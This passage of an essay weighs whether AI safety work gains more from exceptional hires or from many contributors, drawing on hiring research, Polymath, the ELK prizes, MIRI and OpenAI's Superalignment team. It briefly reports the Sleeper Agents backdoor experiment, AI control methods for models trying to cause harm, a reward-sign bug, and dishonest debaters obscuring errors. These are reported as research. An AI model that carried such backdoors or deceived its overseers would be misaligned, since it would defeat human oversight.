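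Competitors' circumstances mattered about as much as their scores. Those from poor countries later wrote about a third fewer papers than those from rich countries with the same score, and received less than half as many citations. By the figures above, a score about 16 points lower would also predict a third fewer papers. A donor who wants more exceptional mathematicians might do better to pay for able students in poor countries to continue in mathematics than to outbid a hedge fund for a medallist.

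### When scientists disappear

Stars also attract money, students and good colleagues, so comparing more and less productive people can't show how much a star adds. A star's sudden death comes closer to an experiment. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) studied 112 eminent life scientists who died while still active. They compared these scientists' co-authors with those of similar scientists who lived. After a death, the co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 percent and stayed down.

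For a star with fifty co-authors, a loss of 5 to 8 percent of each co-author's output adds up to the work of 2.5 to 4 people, on top of the star's own. The losses fell mainly on people who worked on ideas similar to the star's, and depended less on whether they worked in the same place. This is good evidence that eminent scientists help others, but the effect is modest for people at the very top of their field.

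The field as a whole may lose less than the co-authors do. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin found that after a star's death, people who had never worked with the star published about 8 percent more in the star's area. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's suggestion that new ideas have to wait for the previous generation of scientists to die. But it complicates the wider case, because it suggests that a dominant figure can keep newcomers out. That could be a real drawback of relying on stars in a small field, where the same few senior people advise funders and train the juniors.

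Waldinger's *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) is probably the closest comparison of how much people and equipment contribute to research. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists from German and Austrian universities, and Allied bombing destroyed university buildings in the Second World War. Departments varied widely in how many scientists and buildings they lost. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect lasted for decades. Losing stars was especially damaging. Losing 10 percent of its buildings lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect was temporary.

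Universities could rebuild laboratories but apparently couldn't replace the scientists they had lost. That favours spending on researchers, but the comparison doesn't show what a given sum should buy, because 10 percent of the staff and 10 percent of the buildings don't cost the same. Chemists and mathematicians in the 1930s also depended less on expensive equipment than researchers who train large AI models do. And many of the dismissed scientists carried on working abroad, so American departments gained some of what German departments lost.

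### Picking them out beforehand

Written tests have a poor record of identifying good programmers. Sackman and colleagues found that test scores correlated with trainees' course grades but had no detectable correlation with experienced programmers' performance. A more famous report said that good programmers could be identified in advance by whether they had a consistent idea of how a program behaves. According to *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research*, that claim was retracted when more data became available, and an attempt to replicate the result also failed. Years of experience are no better a guide. Among the programmers on Nichols's course, those with more experience were slightly slower.

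For jobs in general, psychologists judge a hiring method by the correlation between candidates' scores and their later performance. A correlation of 0 means the method is useless, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly. Estimates published in 2022 are lower than earlier ones, largely because earlier researchers had over-corrected for having data only on the people who were hired. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same questions, have the highest correlation, at about 0.42. Work samples reach about 0.33, unstructured interviews 0.19 and years of experience 0.07.

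To see what this does to an exceptional hire, suppose an employer has 100 applicants and takes the one with the highest score. On average the top score out of 100 is 2.5 standard deviations above the middle. The expected advantage in performance is that figure times the correlation, *r*. With the spread Jørgensen found among programmers, the typical hire produces e^(0.47 × 2.5 × *r*) times as much as the median applicant:

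| How the employer chooses | Correlation (*r*) | Output of the typical hire, median applicant = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 1.00 | 3.2 |
| One timed task of the kind the job involves | 0.79 | 2.5 |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| Work sample, average over many jobs | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 1.3 |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 1.1 |

The 0.79 comes from Jørgensen's division of the variation. If 63 percent of the variation is between people, a person's speed on one task has a correlation of √0.63 = 0.79 with their lasting speed. That is the best case, because it assumes the job consists of more tasks like the trial.

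With a structured interview, an advantage of 3.2 shrinks to 1.6. The top scorer in the interview has about a one-in-twelve chance of being among the best 1 percent of programmers, compared with nearly one in three for the top scorer on the timed task. Where output is as uneven as it seems to be for scientific papers, a top performer is worth more, but the employer misses just as many of them.

The timed task probably carries over quite well to AI safety engineering. Google DeepMind's paper-reproduction standard is a test of this kind, and the job involves similar work. A paid trial of several weeks would cost little compared with paying the wrong person for years.

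It applies much less well to research leads, because judges often disagree about what a good result would be. The correlations for interviews come from jobs where a supervisor could at least rate the work. Papers and citations are a possible substitute, but in a young field they partly measure agreement with the people who entered it first.

Safety organisations also hire too few people to check how well their own selection methods work. Suppose one has made 25 hires and finds that interview scores correlate with later performance at 0.4. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 0.7. If ten such organisations pooled their records, they could narrow the range to between 0.3 and 0.5, but they would first have to agree on how to rate a researcher's work.

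## Whether a few experts beat many contributors

Even an employer who could reliably pick out exceptional researchers might do better to hire several ordinary ones, or to publish the problem and pay whoever solves it. The choice depends on the problem. When everyone's work adds up, five people can replace one who is five times as productive, but some problems require a particular idea that a crowd may never have.

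### Adding up and single insights

When work adds up, economists often assume that research goes at a speed proportional to

L^λ

Here L is the amount of effective labour, so a person worth five average researchers counts as five. The *parallelisation exponent*, λ, measures how much faster research goes when more people work on it at once. Doubling the labour doubles the speed if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5, because people repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results.

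Suppose λ is 0.5 and ten average researchers would take ten years to solve a problem. If someone worth five of them joins at the start, the time falls to

10 × (10/15)^0.5 ≈ 8.2 years

Five average hires would have the same effect. In this model, an exceptional researcher is better value only if they cost less than those five hires combined. A lower λ makes both options worse by the same amount.

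That slightly understates the exceptional researcher's value, because some of what slows a large team depends on its headcount. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk to each other. One hire raises that to 55, and five hires raise it to 105. If the slowdown came entirely from headcount, the team's speed would be its average ability times its headcount to the power λ. The hire worth five would then cut the time to 7.0 years, while five average hires would cut it to 8.2. The real figure for the exceptional hire is probably between 7.0 and 8.2 years, since a very productive person can also duplicate others' work.

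Now suppose that the problem needs one idea. An expert has a 10 percent chance of having it in any given year, and an amateur has a 0.1 percent chance. The number of amateurs who together match the expert is

ln(0.9) / ln(0.999) ≈ 105

A prize that attracts 105 amateurs is then as good as the expert, and may well be cheaper. But if an amateur's chance is zero, even a million of them are no use. The donor usually doesn't know which is true. If the two are equally likely, 105 amateurs have about a 5 percent chance between them, and no crowd, however large, can do better than 50 percent. The calculation also assumes that the amateurs try different things, since a hundred people who start from the same mistaken assumption are not much better than one.

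The expert's 10 percent is also somewhat doubtful, because when nobody has solved a field's main problem, most of its experts may just know a lot about approaches that don't work.

Many problems fall between these two cases, because anyone can produce something but only the best attempt counts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a simple formula for this in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. If the quality of attempts follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts is on average μ + σa, where a depends only on N and is about 1.5 for ten attempts, 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand. An expert whose typical attempt is 2.5 standard deviations above the crowd's average matches the best of a hundred amateurs, and one only slightly better, at 3.2, matches the best of a thousand.

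Wang and colleagues tested this on AI agents rather than people. On the same budget, groups of agents running a small, cheap model beat a few copies of a leading model on four of eight tasks. How the cheap agents worked together mattered a lot. On a task that required writing a mathematical proof a computer can check, the best of a hundred agents working alone scored 19 out of 100. When a hundred agents worked in ten teams of ten and shared notes, the best team scored 55. A single team of a hundred did worse than ten teams of ten on all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried it. A program could score every attempt in these experiments, so nobody had to read through the failures.

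In AI safety, when people test models for dangerous behaviour or work through a backlog of experiments, each extra person's work mostly adds to the total. Two people who attack a model's safeguards from different directions find more flaws than one, and neither has to wait for the other. Theoretical problems depend more on a single insight. A hundred people who each half understand the mathematics of debate, where two AI systems argue before a human judge, don't together produce a proof that honesty wins. Interpretability probably depends on an insight at first and on many contributors later, since somebody has to think of a method before others can apply it to different parts of a model.

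### How much faster larger teams go

Economists have tried to estimate λ for whole economies. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report that US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen somewhat. They mostly assume that λ is 1, which attributes the whole gap to ideas getting harder to find. They also check their results with λ at 3/4 and say there is no consensus on the right value. They expect λ to be lower over a single year than over decades, because a field that doubles suddenly has to take less able recruits and repeats more work.

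In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used the same figures to estimate λ instead of assuming it. They got 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, so they couldn't rule out zero. Research effort and productivity both rose steadily, with a correlation of 0.974, which makes it hard to separate the effect of λ from the effect of harder problems. For that purpose, 67 years of data are only about as informative as three. These data therefore can't settle Yudkowsky and Hallquist's disagreement over why science hasn't sped up.

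Progress on Stockfish, a free chess program, has been less steady, which makes it easier to study. Erdil and colleagues compared the program's improvement with the number of tests its developers ran each day and estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. This is their most precise estimate, but it measures the effect of adding experiments, which may differ from the effect of adding people. The developers may also have run more tests when they had promising ideas. For computer vision and three other kinds of software, the estimates range from 1.3 to 2.1, but each is compatible with anything from below 0.4 to above 5. These ranges are wide mostly because Erdil and colleagues started from a very wide range of guesses and had only a single rate of progress for each field to narrow them.

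Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, found an average of only about 0.2 across many earlier studies, which means that doubling the resources speeds research up by 15 percent. The estimates tended to be higher when researchers measured resources by labour, so 0.2 is probably too low for people. They also found some sign that journals had published a skewed selection of results.

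A single λ can't be right at every scale. If λ is 0.4, a thousand researchers are equivalent to a hundred working 2.5 times as fast, which is believable, but also to one researcher working 16 times as fast, which is far too low a speed to replace a whole field. A team of ten and a field of a thousand could easily have different exponents.

### Late software projects

Fred Brooks, who had managed a large operating-system project at IBM, put the same idea more bluntly in the 1970s when he wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The busiest people have to train the newcomers, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed.

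Suppose a ten-person project has 25 person-months of work left and will finish in 2.5 months. The manager adds five people. For two months they produce nothing, and each takes up half the time of the colleague who trains them. The team completes 15 person-months of work in that time, and the fifteen people then need another 20 days to do the remaining 10. The project finishes after 2.7 months, slightly later than it would have without the new hires. They would have helped if the project had had more than three months left. A single hire who was as productive as five people once trained would have taken up half of only one colleague's time, and the project would have finished in 2.4 months.

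Brooks's law is a reason to prefer one exceptional hire to several ordinary ones, but only when time is short. Most safety research has years to run, so the law is more relevant to work such as testing a new model in the weeks before its release.

Researchers have looked for a wider version of the law in open-source software, where anybody can see who changed what. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Gut and Goldman, 2024) describes two teams from the Swiss university ETH Zurich that sampled projects from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and reached opposite conclusions using similar statistics. One team found that doubling the number of developers multiplied output by about 2.5, equivalent to a λ of 4/3, while the other found that larger teams were less productive per person.

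Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, offer a likely explanation. Most GitHub projects have tiny teams. As a tiny team grows, its members start working on each other's code more, and developers who work with more colleagues tend to produce more. A sample of mostly small projects can therefore overstate the benefit of adding people. Gote and colleagues picked 201 projects spread evenly across team sizes, from two people to more than 1,700. With the pattern of collaboration held fixed, a team twice as large produced 22 to 30 percent less per person, which puts λ between 0.49 and 0.64.

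An employer can't hold the pattern of collaboration fixed, because it changes as the team grows. When it is allowed to change, Gote and colleagues' figures imply that output per person falls 13 to 21 percent with each doubling of the team, which gives a λ of roughly 0.66 to 0.80. This may overstate the loss, because they counted everyone who had changed the code in a 42-week period, and big open-source projects attract many people who fix one small thing and leave. Those people lower the average without slowing anyone down. Team size by itself explained less than 15 percent of the differences in output, so who is on the team and how they work must matter far more.

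The table applies these estimates to the ten-person team above, which would take ten years without help and gains a hire worth five people.

| Evidence | What counts as input | λ | Time after the hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequeira and Neves's average of earlier studies | Mostly research spending and staff | 0.2 | 9.2 years |
| Stockfish | Tests per day | 0.39 | 8.5 years |
| GitHub, collaboration held fixed | Developers | 0.49 to 0.64 | 7.7 to 8.2 years |
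| GitHub, no adjustment | Developers | 0.66 to 0.80 | 7.2 to 7.7 years |
| US productivity | Research spending divided by wages | 1.33 (zero not ruled out) | 5.8 years |

None of these estimates comes from AI safety. If λ for a safety team is about 0.4 to 0.8, as the chess and GitHub figures suggest, a hire worth five people takes one and a half to three years off a ten-year problem. That is a lot for one person, but much less than "five times as productive" suggests.

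### What crowds have solved

In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large number of people could solve a research problem together in public. The first Polymath project looked for a simpler proof of a theorem about noughts and crosses in many dimensions. Roughly, the theorem says that if the board has enough dimensions, anyone who fills a fixed share of the squares must complete a line. The existing proof was difficult and used tools from a distant part of mathematics. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014) recounts that the contributors found an elementary proof within about seven weeks.

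Polymath had fewer contributors than the idea suggests. *Update on the polymath project* reports nearly 300 substantive mathematical comments from about 14 people in the first week. After seven weeks, the project's timeline credited 23 people. Researchers who later analysed 1,228 comments found that Gowers and Terence Tao had written the most and were among the most highly rated. Both have won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. People who made only a few comments sometimes had a large influence on the proof, and academic seniority didn't predict whose comments mattered. Polymath is good evidence for letting strangers contribute, but two exceptional mathematicians ran it and did much of the work.

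In a smaller experiment, the third "mini-polymath", 27 adults worked together online on a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) reports that they solved it in 74 minutes with 174 comments, after the word "windmill" misled several of them. Olympiad contestants are gifted teenagers who work alone and get four and a half hours for three problems, an average of 90 minutes each. The group was therefore only 16 minutes faster than the average time allowed to one contestant.

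In work on the gaps between prime numbers, two individuals each found a new method, and a group then got better results from both. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone and almost unknown, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes are less than 70 million apart. Nobody had proved this for any fixed distance before. Zhang remarked that the figure wasn't the best possible, and a Polymath project soon brought it down to 4,680. James Maynard, also working alone, then found a different method that gave 600, and a second round of the project reached 246.

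In *Marginality and Problem-Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani studied 166 scientific problems that large companies' laboratories had posted online for anyone to try. More than 12,000 scientists took part, and the companies got a usable answer to a little under a third of the problems. The judges didn't know who had submitted each solution. People were more likely to win if their own field was further from the problem's.

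This is encouraging for the single-insight model because it suggests that outsiders have some chance of success and try different things from insiders. But these outsiders were scientists, and the companies chose problems they could describe exactly and whose solutions they could test. It is also unclear how many of the problems the companies' own staff would have solved with a few more months.

Foldit, an online game, comes closer to using real amateurs. Players fold a model of a protein and score points for making its shape more physically plausible. In a 2010 test on ten proteins whose structures weren't yet public, players did better than a leading automatic method on five and about equally well on three. The following year, players took three weeks to model an enzyme from a monkey virus well enough for scientists to work out its structure, which the scientists had failed to do for more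 than a decade. Most of the best players had little training in biochemistry. Tens of thousands of people had tried the game by then, but the model the scientists used came from three members of one team who improved on each other's versions. Foldit's designers had in effect found some exceptional people who probably wouldn't have applied for a job in a laboratory.

The Good Judgment Project looked for such people while competing in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Its several thousand volunteers gave probabilities for world events. After each year, the project named the best 2 percent "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. Philip Tetlock, one of its leaders, reports that about 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, so most of them hadn't just been lucky. Teams of superforecasters also beat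 prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, by 15 to 30 percent.

At forecasting, a small selected group did better than a large open one. The project could select so well because it asked hundreds of questions, most of which had a clear answer within a year. AI safety researchers have few tasks with such clear and quick results, though engineers have some. The project also found its experts through an open competition, not by their credentials, so the choice between a crowd and a few exceptional people seems somewhat false.

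### Prizes in AI safety

AI safety's best-known open call came from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded. The call sought solutions to a problem named *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. For example, an AI might guard a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and holds a photograph of it in front of the camera, the video will still look fine, but the AI may internally represent that the diamond is gone. Ordinary training could teach the AI to report this, but could just as easily teach it to report whatever a person watching the video would believe. Developers need a training method that reliably makes the AI report what it represents about the diamond.

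In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for proposed methods. Entrants needed only an idea that survived criticism, not working software. When several people sent in similar ideas, the centre could post a description along with a counterexample, a story in which the method would fail. Later entries then had to deal with that counterexample too, according to the centre's *Prizes for ELK proposals*. This stopped people from repeating each other's mistakes, one of the main causes of inefficiency in crowds, but it depended on experts to find the flaws.

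The first round of the Alignment Research Center's ELK contest drew 30 proposals from 25 people, and *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in awards. Sam Marks won the largest, $20,000. Another winner, Jacob Hilton, worked at OpenAI at the time. By the end of the contest, the center had received 197 proposals. It awarded prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 to 32 of them, about one in six, and honourable mentions of $1,000 to another 24, for a total of $274,000.

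Holden Karnofsky, who had questioned the Singularity Institute about its budget in 2011, would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he sat on the centre's board, according to a copy of the *ELK First Round Contest Winners* announcement. He had never written any machine learning code of his own and spent about 20 to 30 hours on the problem. He had been reading about AI risk for years, but he had no technical job in the field and still matched professional researchers. Either useful ideas about ELK didn't require much specialist skill, or the prizes were easy to win.

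Entrants also helped each other. One winner commented under the announcement that they would have been only half as likely to have their idea without an earlier comment by Scott Viteri, and suggested giving him a quarter of the prize money. The reasoning is that half the idea's value would have existed anyway, and the other half needed both people, so they should split that half equally.

None of the 197 proposals solved the problem. The centre's staff hadn't solved it either, and they later published a paper on a mathematical question that had become central to their approach. So the contest doesn't show that experts do better. It is also only weak evidence against crowds. If each proposal had a 0.1 percent chance of being the answer, there was an 82 percent chance that all of them would fail. But if each had a 2 percent chance, all of them would fail less than one time in fifty, so the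 result is evidence against a chance that high.

The contest may have been more useful for finding people. Hilton later joined the centre, and Marks went on to do safety research at Anthropic. Perhaps both would have done so anyway, but their entries showed employers how they thought about the kind of problem where interviews are least reliable.

Later in 2022 another group of researchers announced the Inverse Scaling Prize, which asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. This suited a crowd much better, because each example was useful by itself and the organisers could check an entry by running it on models of different sizes. They offered up to $250,000 but awarded only eleven third prizes of $5,000 each. Google researchers then tried the eleven tasks on a larger model and found that performance kept getting worse on only four of them. The public had produced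 a good collection of examples, but not the important and lasting failure that the top prize was for.

A much larger contest outside AI safety had a similar result. The ARC Prize, which is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, offered about $1 million for programs that could solve visual puzzles designed to be easy for people. In the first year, 1,430 teams submitted 17,789 entries and the best score rose from 33 to 55.5 percent, but nobody scored high enough to win the grand prize (ARC Prize, 2024). The 2025 contest used harder puzzles, the winner scored 24 percent, and again nobody won the grand prize. Open contests seem to be good at improving scores but less reliable at producing the idea the organisers hope for.

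### Work that has to be done in order

Some researchers think that neither more experts nor more amateurs will help much, because the important steps have to come one after another. One version of the argument assumes that making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of work. Nine hundred of them divide into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other hundred consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, because every idea depends on the one before, so the work takes at least 25 years however many people do it. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer leaves too little time to finish, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of the divisible work.

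The same people say that the strongest safety researchers don't speed each other up. Each new one tends to start a separate line of work, and assistants might at best double the pace of a line. If every line would succeed after exactly 30 years, adding a second or a twentieth brilliant researcher would not bring success any sooner.

Some lines of research take longer than others, so adding researchers on separate lines shortens the expected wait for the first success. Suppose each line takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely. One researcher takes 30 years on average. With three researchers on separate lines, the first success comes after 20 years on average, and with nine it comes after 14. Nineteen researchers reduce the average only to 12 years, and it can never fall below 10. On these assumptions, the first few people who can lead a new line of research are very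 valuable, but the twentieth adds little.

A hire can also speed up the work that has to be done in order. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing: if a tenth of a job has to be done in order, extra workers can never make the whole job more than ten times as fast. If a project would take one person 100 years, ten of them strictly in sequence, ten people would need 10 + 90/10 = 19 years and fifteen would need 16. If an eleventh person could do the sequential part twice as fast, the team would need 5 + 90/11 ≈ 13 years. Matching that would take about 18 ordinary hires on top of the original ten.

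That is probably a better argument for exceptional researchers than the claim that they produce more. But it only works if the steps are slow because thinking is slow. A brilliant researcher can't speed up a step that is slow because a model takes three months to train, or because the field takes years to give up a bad idea.

If the sequence can't be shortened, extra calendar time becomes more valuable than extra people, because no number of extra staff can speed up the strictly sequential part. Time has an advantage even in the adding-up model. For a team with a ten-year deadline, one extra year helps as much as 21 percent more staff if λ is 0.5, and as much as 61 percent more if λ is 0.2. This strengthens the case for policy work that delays dangerous systems, as long as somebody uses the extra time to work on the sequential problems.

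Nobody knows how much AI safety research has to be done in sequence rather than divided among many people. People who argue that much of it does usually have theory in mind, and accept that the work of observing how present models behave can be divided well. They cite the history of physics and mathematics, where it took new generations to replace bad concepts. That history is suggestive, but it can't be used to estimate how much of the work in a field this young is sequential. The economist Phil Trammell (2026) writes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that the limits on dividing up research have "barely been studied".

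Trammell also points out that these limits can change. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it hires, because they have to try each change before they know what to try next. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once. Software that lets a hundred safety researchers run experiments without interfering with each other would have a similar effect, and an exceptional programmer who built it could contribute far more than their own research output.

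## What programmers and cognitive scientists have contributed to AI safety

Employers have been hiring programmers and cognitive scientists for AI safety work long enough to leave a record, but none of the cases has a control group. Nobody ran the same project without the hires, or spent the same salaries on a matched set of ordinary researchers. The nearest substitutes are what the same people achieved after they moved to another project, and how soon a different group reached the same result.

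### MIRI's unpublished research

MIRI (2017) told donors that it was starting to explore new lines of research alongside its mathematical work. A year later it appealed for software engineers. In *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, said that MIRI hoped to find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network's numbers during training, that would produce systems people could understand from the start. Engineers would build software to test the researchers' ideas, much of it in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

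Soares wrote that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with an unusual kind of mathematician, but could now make progress with excellent engineers. The hiring standard was the level of a very good Google programmer. He added that applicants did not need extraordinary test scores or "a halo of destiny". MIRI was now looking for very different people from the olympiad medallists in the 2012 plan.

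MIRI found most of its hires through free four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists. In late 2018 it had predicted six to eight research hires by the end of 2019. MIRI (2019) reported eight, with a ninth about to start, for a research team of 20. The hires included Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at Google and on OpenAI's program for playing the video game *Dota 2*, and Edward Kmett, who was well known among Haskell programmers.

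At the end of 2019 Soares said the research had progressed more slowly than expected but steadily, and that he expected exciting results reasonably soon. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quotes him as saying a year later that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether it had failed because they had carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard or because the underlying theory was wrong.

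MIRI spent about $6 million in 2019 and slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. For 20 researchers over two years, that is about $335,000 per researcher per year ($13.4 million / 40). The engineering programme cost less than $13.4 million, because the total also covers the mathematicians, the workshops and moving staff during the pandemic.

Good engineers evidently couldn't make up for whatever was wrong. If the theory was wrong, an engineer five times as productive would only have revealed that sooner. The ideas had come from Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Benya Fallenstein, and the engineers' job was to test and extend them. In 2012 a commenter had asked who would catch Yudkowsky's mistakes if he surrounded himself with mathematicians, and the same question applies to programmers.

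The later work of people who left MIRI is some evidence of their ability. Buck Shlegeris, who did most of MIRI's interviews with engineers, later co-founded Redwood Research, which developed "AI control", a set of methods for getting useful work from an AI safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Evan Hubinger, whom MIRI hired in 2019, moved to Anthropic and led a 2024 experiment called *Sleeper Agents*. His team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024, and found that standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Both lines of work have had far more influence than anything known to have come from MIRI's secret programme.

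This comparison has problems. Hubinger had his own published research plans at MIRI and was not mainly working on the secret programme. By 2023, he and Shlegeris also had much more capable models to experiment on. They are also the two former staff whose later work became famous, so they are a poor guide to the rest.

The failure is hard to learn from because MIRI kept most results private by default, partly out of fear that its insights might help people build more capable AI. It expected this secrecy to make researchers harder to recruit and assess, reduce feedback from outsiders and leave donors less able to judge its work. Those are fairly serious handicaps for a project that may have rested on a mistaken theory, and the missing feedback could partly explain the failure.

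Commenting on an appeal by MIRI (2025), an employee wrote that the research push had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. Those views are consistent, since someone who gave the project a one in ten chance of success should have expected it to fail and could still have thought it worth $13 million. But a single failure is weak evidence about whether the chance was one in ten or one in a hundred, and outsiders have never seen the work they would need to make an estimate. The same employee called MIRI's earlier mathematical research a "slam dunk".

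By 2023 MIRI had changed direction. MIRI (2024) explained that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, because it thought technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time and because the public and politicians had responded to its warnings better than it had expected. One staff member disagreed, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and that it should hire more people for experimental work. MIRI had also helped set up a shared office for Redwood and other groups, and often sent engineers there if they didn't fit its own narrow needs, so some of the benefit of its recruiting went to other organisations.

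### Engineers at the AI companies

Companies wanted engineers for experiments on existing models, which give quicker feedback than a search for new foundations. Catherine Olsson, then an engineer at Google Brain, wrote 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), a guide for programmers who wanted to enter the field. According to a 2022 update, the need for engineers was even greater and newcomers no longer had to know as much about AI safety. The update cited *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, in which Andy Jones of Anthropic wrote that a shortage of great engineers was limiting the company's safety work, and that several other organisations had told him the same.

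Daniel Ziegler, a good example of such a hire, left a doctorate in machine learning at Stanford, prepared for about six weeks and got an engineering job at OpenAI. In 2019 he was the first author of *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, which used people's judgments of which text is better to train a language model. During one overnight run, a mistake in the code reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write sexually explicit text in fluent English, because that was what the human raters liked least. A careful programmer is worth having on such a project, because a small coding mistake can make the training reward the behavior it was meant to discourage.

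Engineering also extended interpretability research from toy models to commercial ones. A single unit in a neural network often responds to several unrelated things. To separate these, researchers can train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to re-express the first network's activity as a long list of features, with only a few active at a time. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In October 2023 Anthropic did this for a tiny single-layer model. By May 2024 it had extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. The basic idea was the same, and most of what changed was the software needed to handle enormous amounts of data.

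But OpenAI published a similar analysis of GPT-4, with 16 million features, about two weeks later. If Anthropic had been short of engineers that spring, a result of this kind might have come only two weeks later, or later still, since OpenAI's team was building on what Anthropic had published the previous October. Still, when several well-funded companies are pursuing the same idea, an extra engineer at one of them may add little that the others wouldn't soon have produced.

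Programmers have sometimes contributed ideas as well as software. Nelson Elhage built developer tools at the payments company Stripe before joining Anthropic. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), on which he was first author, gave interpretability researchers much of their vocabulary. This is probably the clearest example of what advocates of hiring exceptional programmers have in mind, though an employer might not have been able to predict it from his earlier work.

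### Superalignment

OpenAI made the most ambitious attempt to recruit talent for a single safety problem. In July 2023 it announced its Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had already secured. The company sought excellent machine learning researchers and engineers, including people who had never worked on alignment, because it regarded this as a machine learning problem.

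The team's main paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, appeared that December with twelve authors. People will eventually have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are, so the team looked for a version of the problem it could study immediately. It had a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, label the answers to various questions, including many it got wrong. It then trained GPT-4 on those labels. The team measured success as

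(student's score − weak supervisor's score) / (GPT-4's score with correct labels − weak supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60, the student 76, and GPT-4 trained on correct labels 80, the student has recovered 16 of the 20 points, or 80 percent of the gap. On standard language tasks, the team raised the typical figure from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent by training the student to favor its own confident answers. On predicting which reply a person would prefer, the task closest to how real assistants are trained, the figure was only about 10 percent.

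This was a clever experiment and other groups quickly built on it, but it was a first step. The team also announced $10 million in grants for outside researchers. Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into its four-year plan. Leike said that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and had been "sailing against the wind". *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it never received close to the promised 20 percent of computing power and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

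Superalignment had some of the most respected people in the field, so a lack of talent doesn't explain its end. A donor could take this as evidence that the employer matters as much as the hire. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks, so the field kept most of what OpenAI lost. It is less clear what Superalignment would have achieved with everything it had been promised, because it lasted only ten months of a planned four years.

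### Social scientists and debate

Irving, a computer scientist, and Askell, a philosopher, wrote *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They argued that developers who want to train AI on human judgments need to know when those judgments are reliable, and can find out only by running experiments on people. When OpenAI announced the paper, it said it was starting this research and hiring social scientists to work on it full time.

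OpenAI ran experiments of this kind in the second half of 2019. People argued opposite sides of physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics than the debaters. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano wrote up the results with Irving and Long Ouyang, who had a doctorate in cognitive psychology from Stanford. Dishonest debaters were good at using an ambiguous term and then changing its meaning under pressure, so the team added a form of cross-examination to stop them.

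It then ran into a more serious difficulty. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing an error that neither side can find. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can't point to the mistake, so the judge has no reason to believe the objection. Barnes called this the problem of obfuscated arguments. In 2025 Irving, by then at UK AISI, and the theorists Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version of debate that avoids the problem under certain assumptions. So experiments on people exposed a flaw in a safety method before anyone relied on it, and mathematicians found a possible fix. That is about as good a result as anyone could have hoped for from the 2019 appeal, though only one of the four people who ran the experiments was trained as a cognitive scientist.

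The appeal opened perhaps two posts a year at most, for people near the top of quantitative cognitive science, though many readers took its title to promise more. In 2026, Voudouris and colleagues found that cognitive science still had only a limited role at the companies. Because there were so few posts, the small number of results is weak evidence about how useful another cognitive scientist would be.

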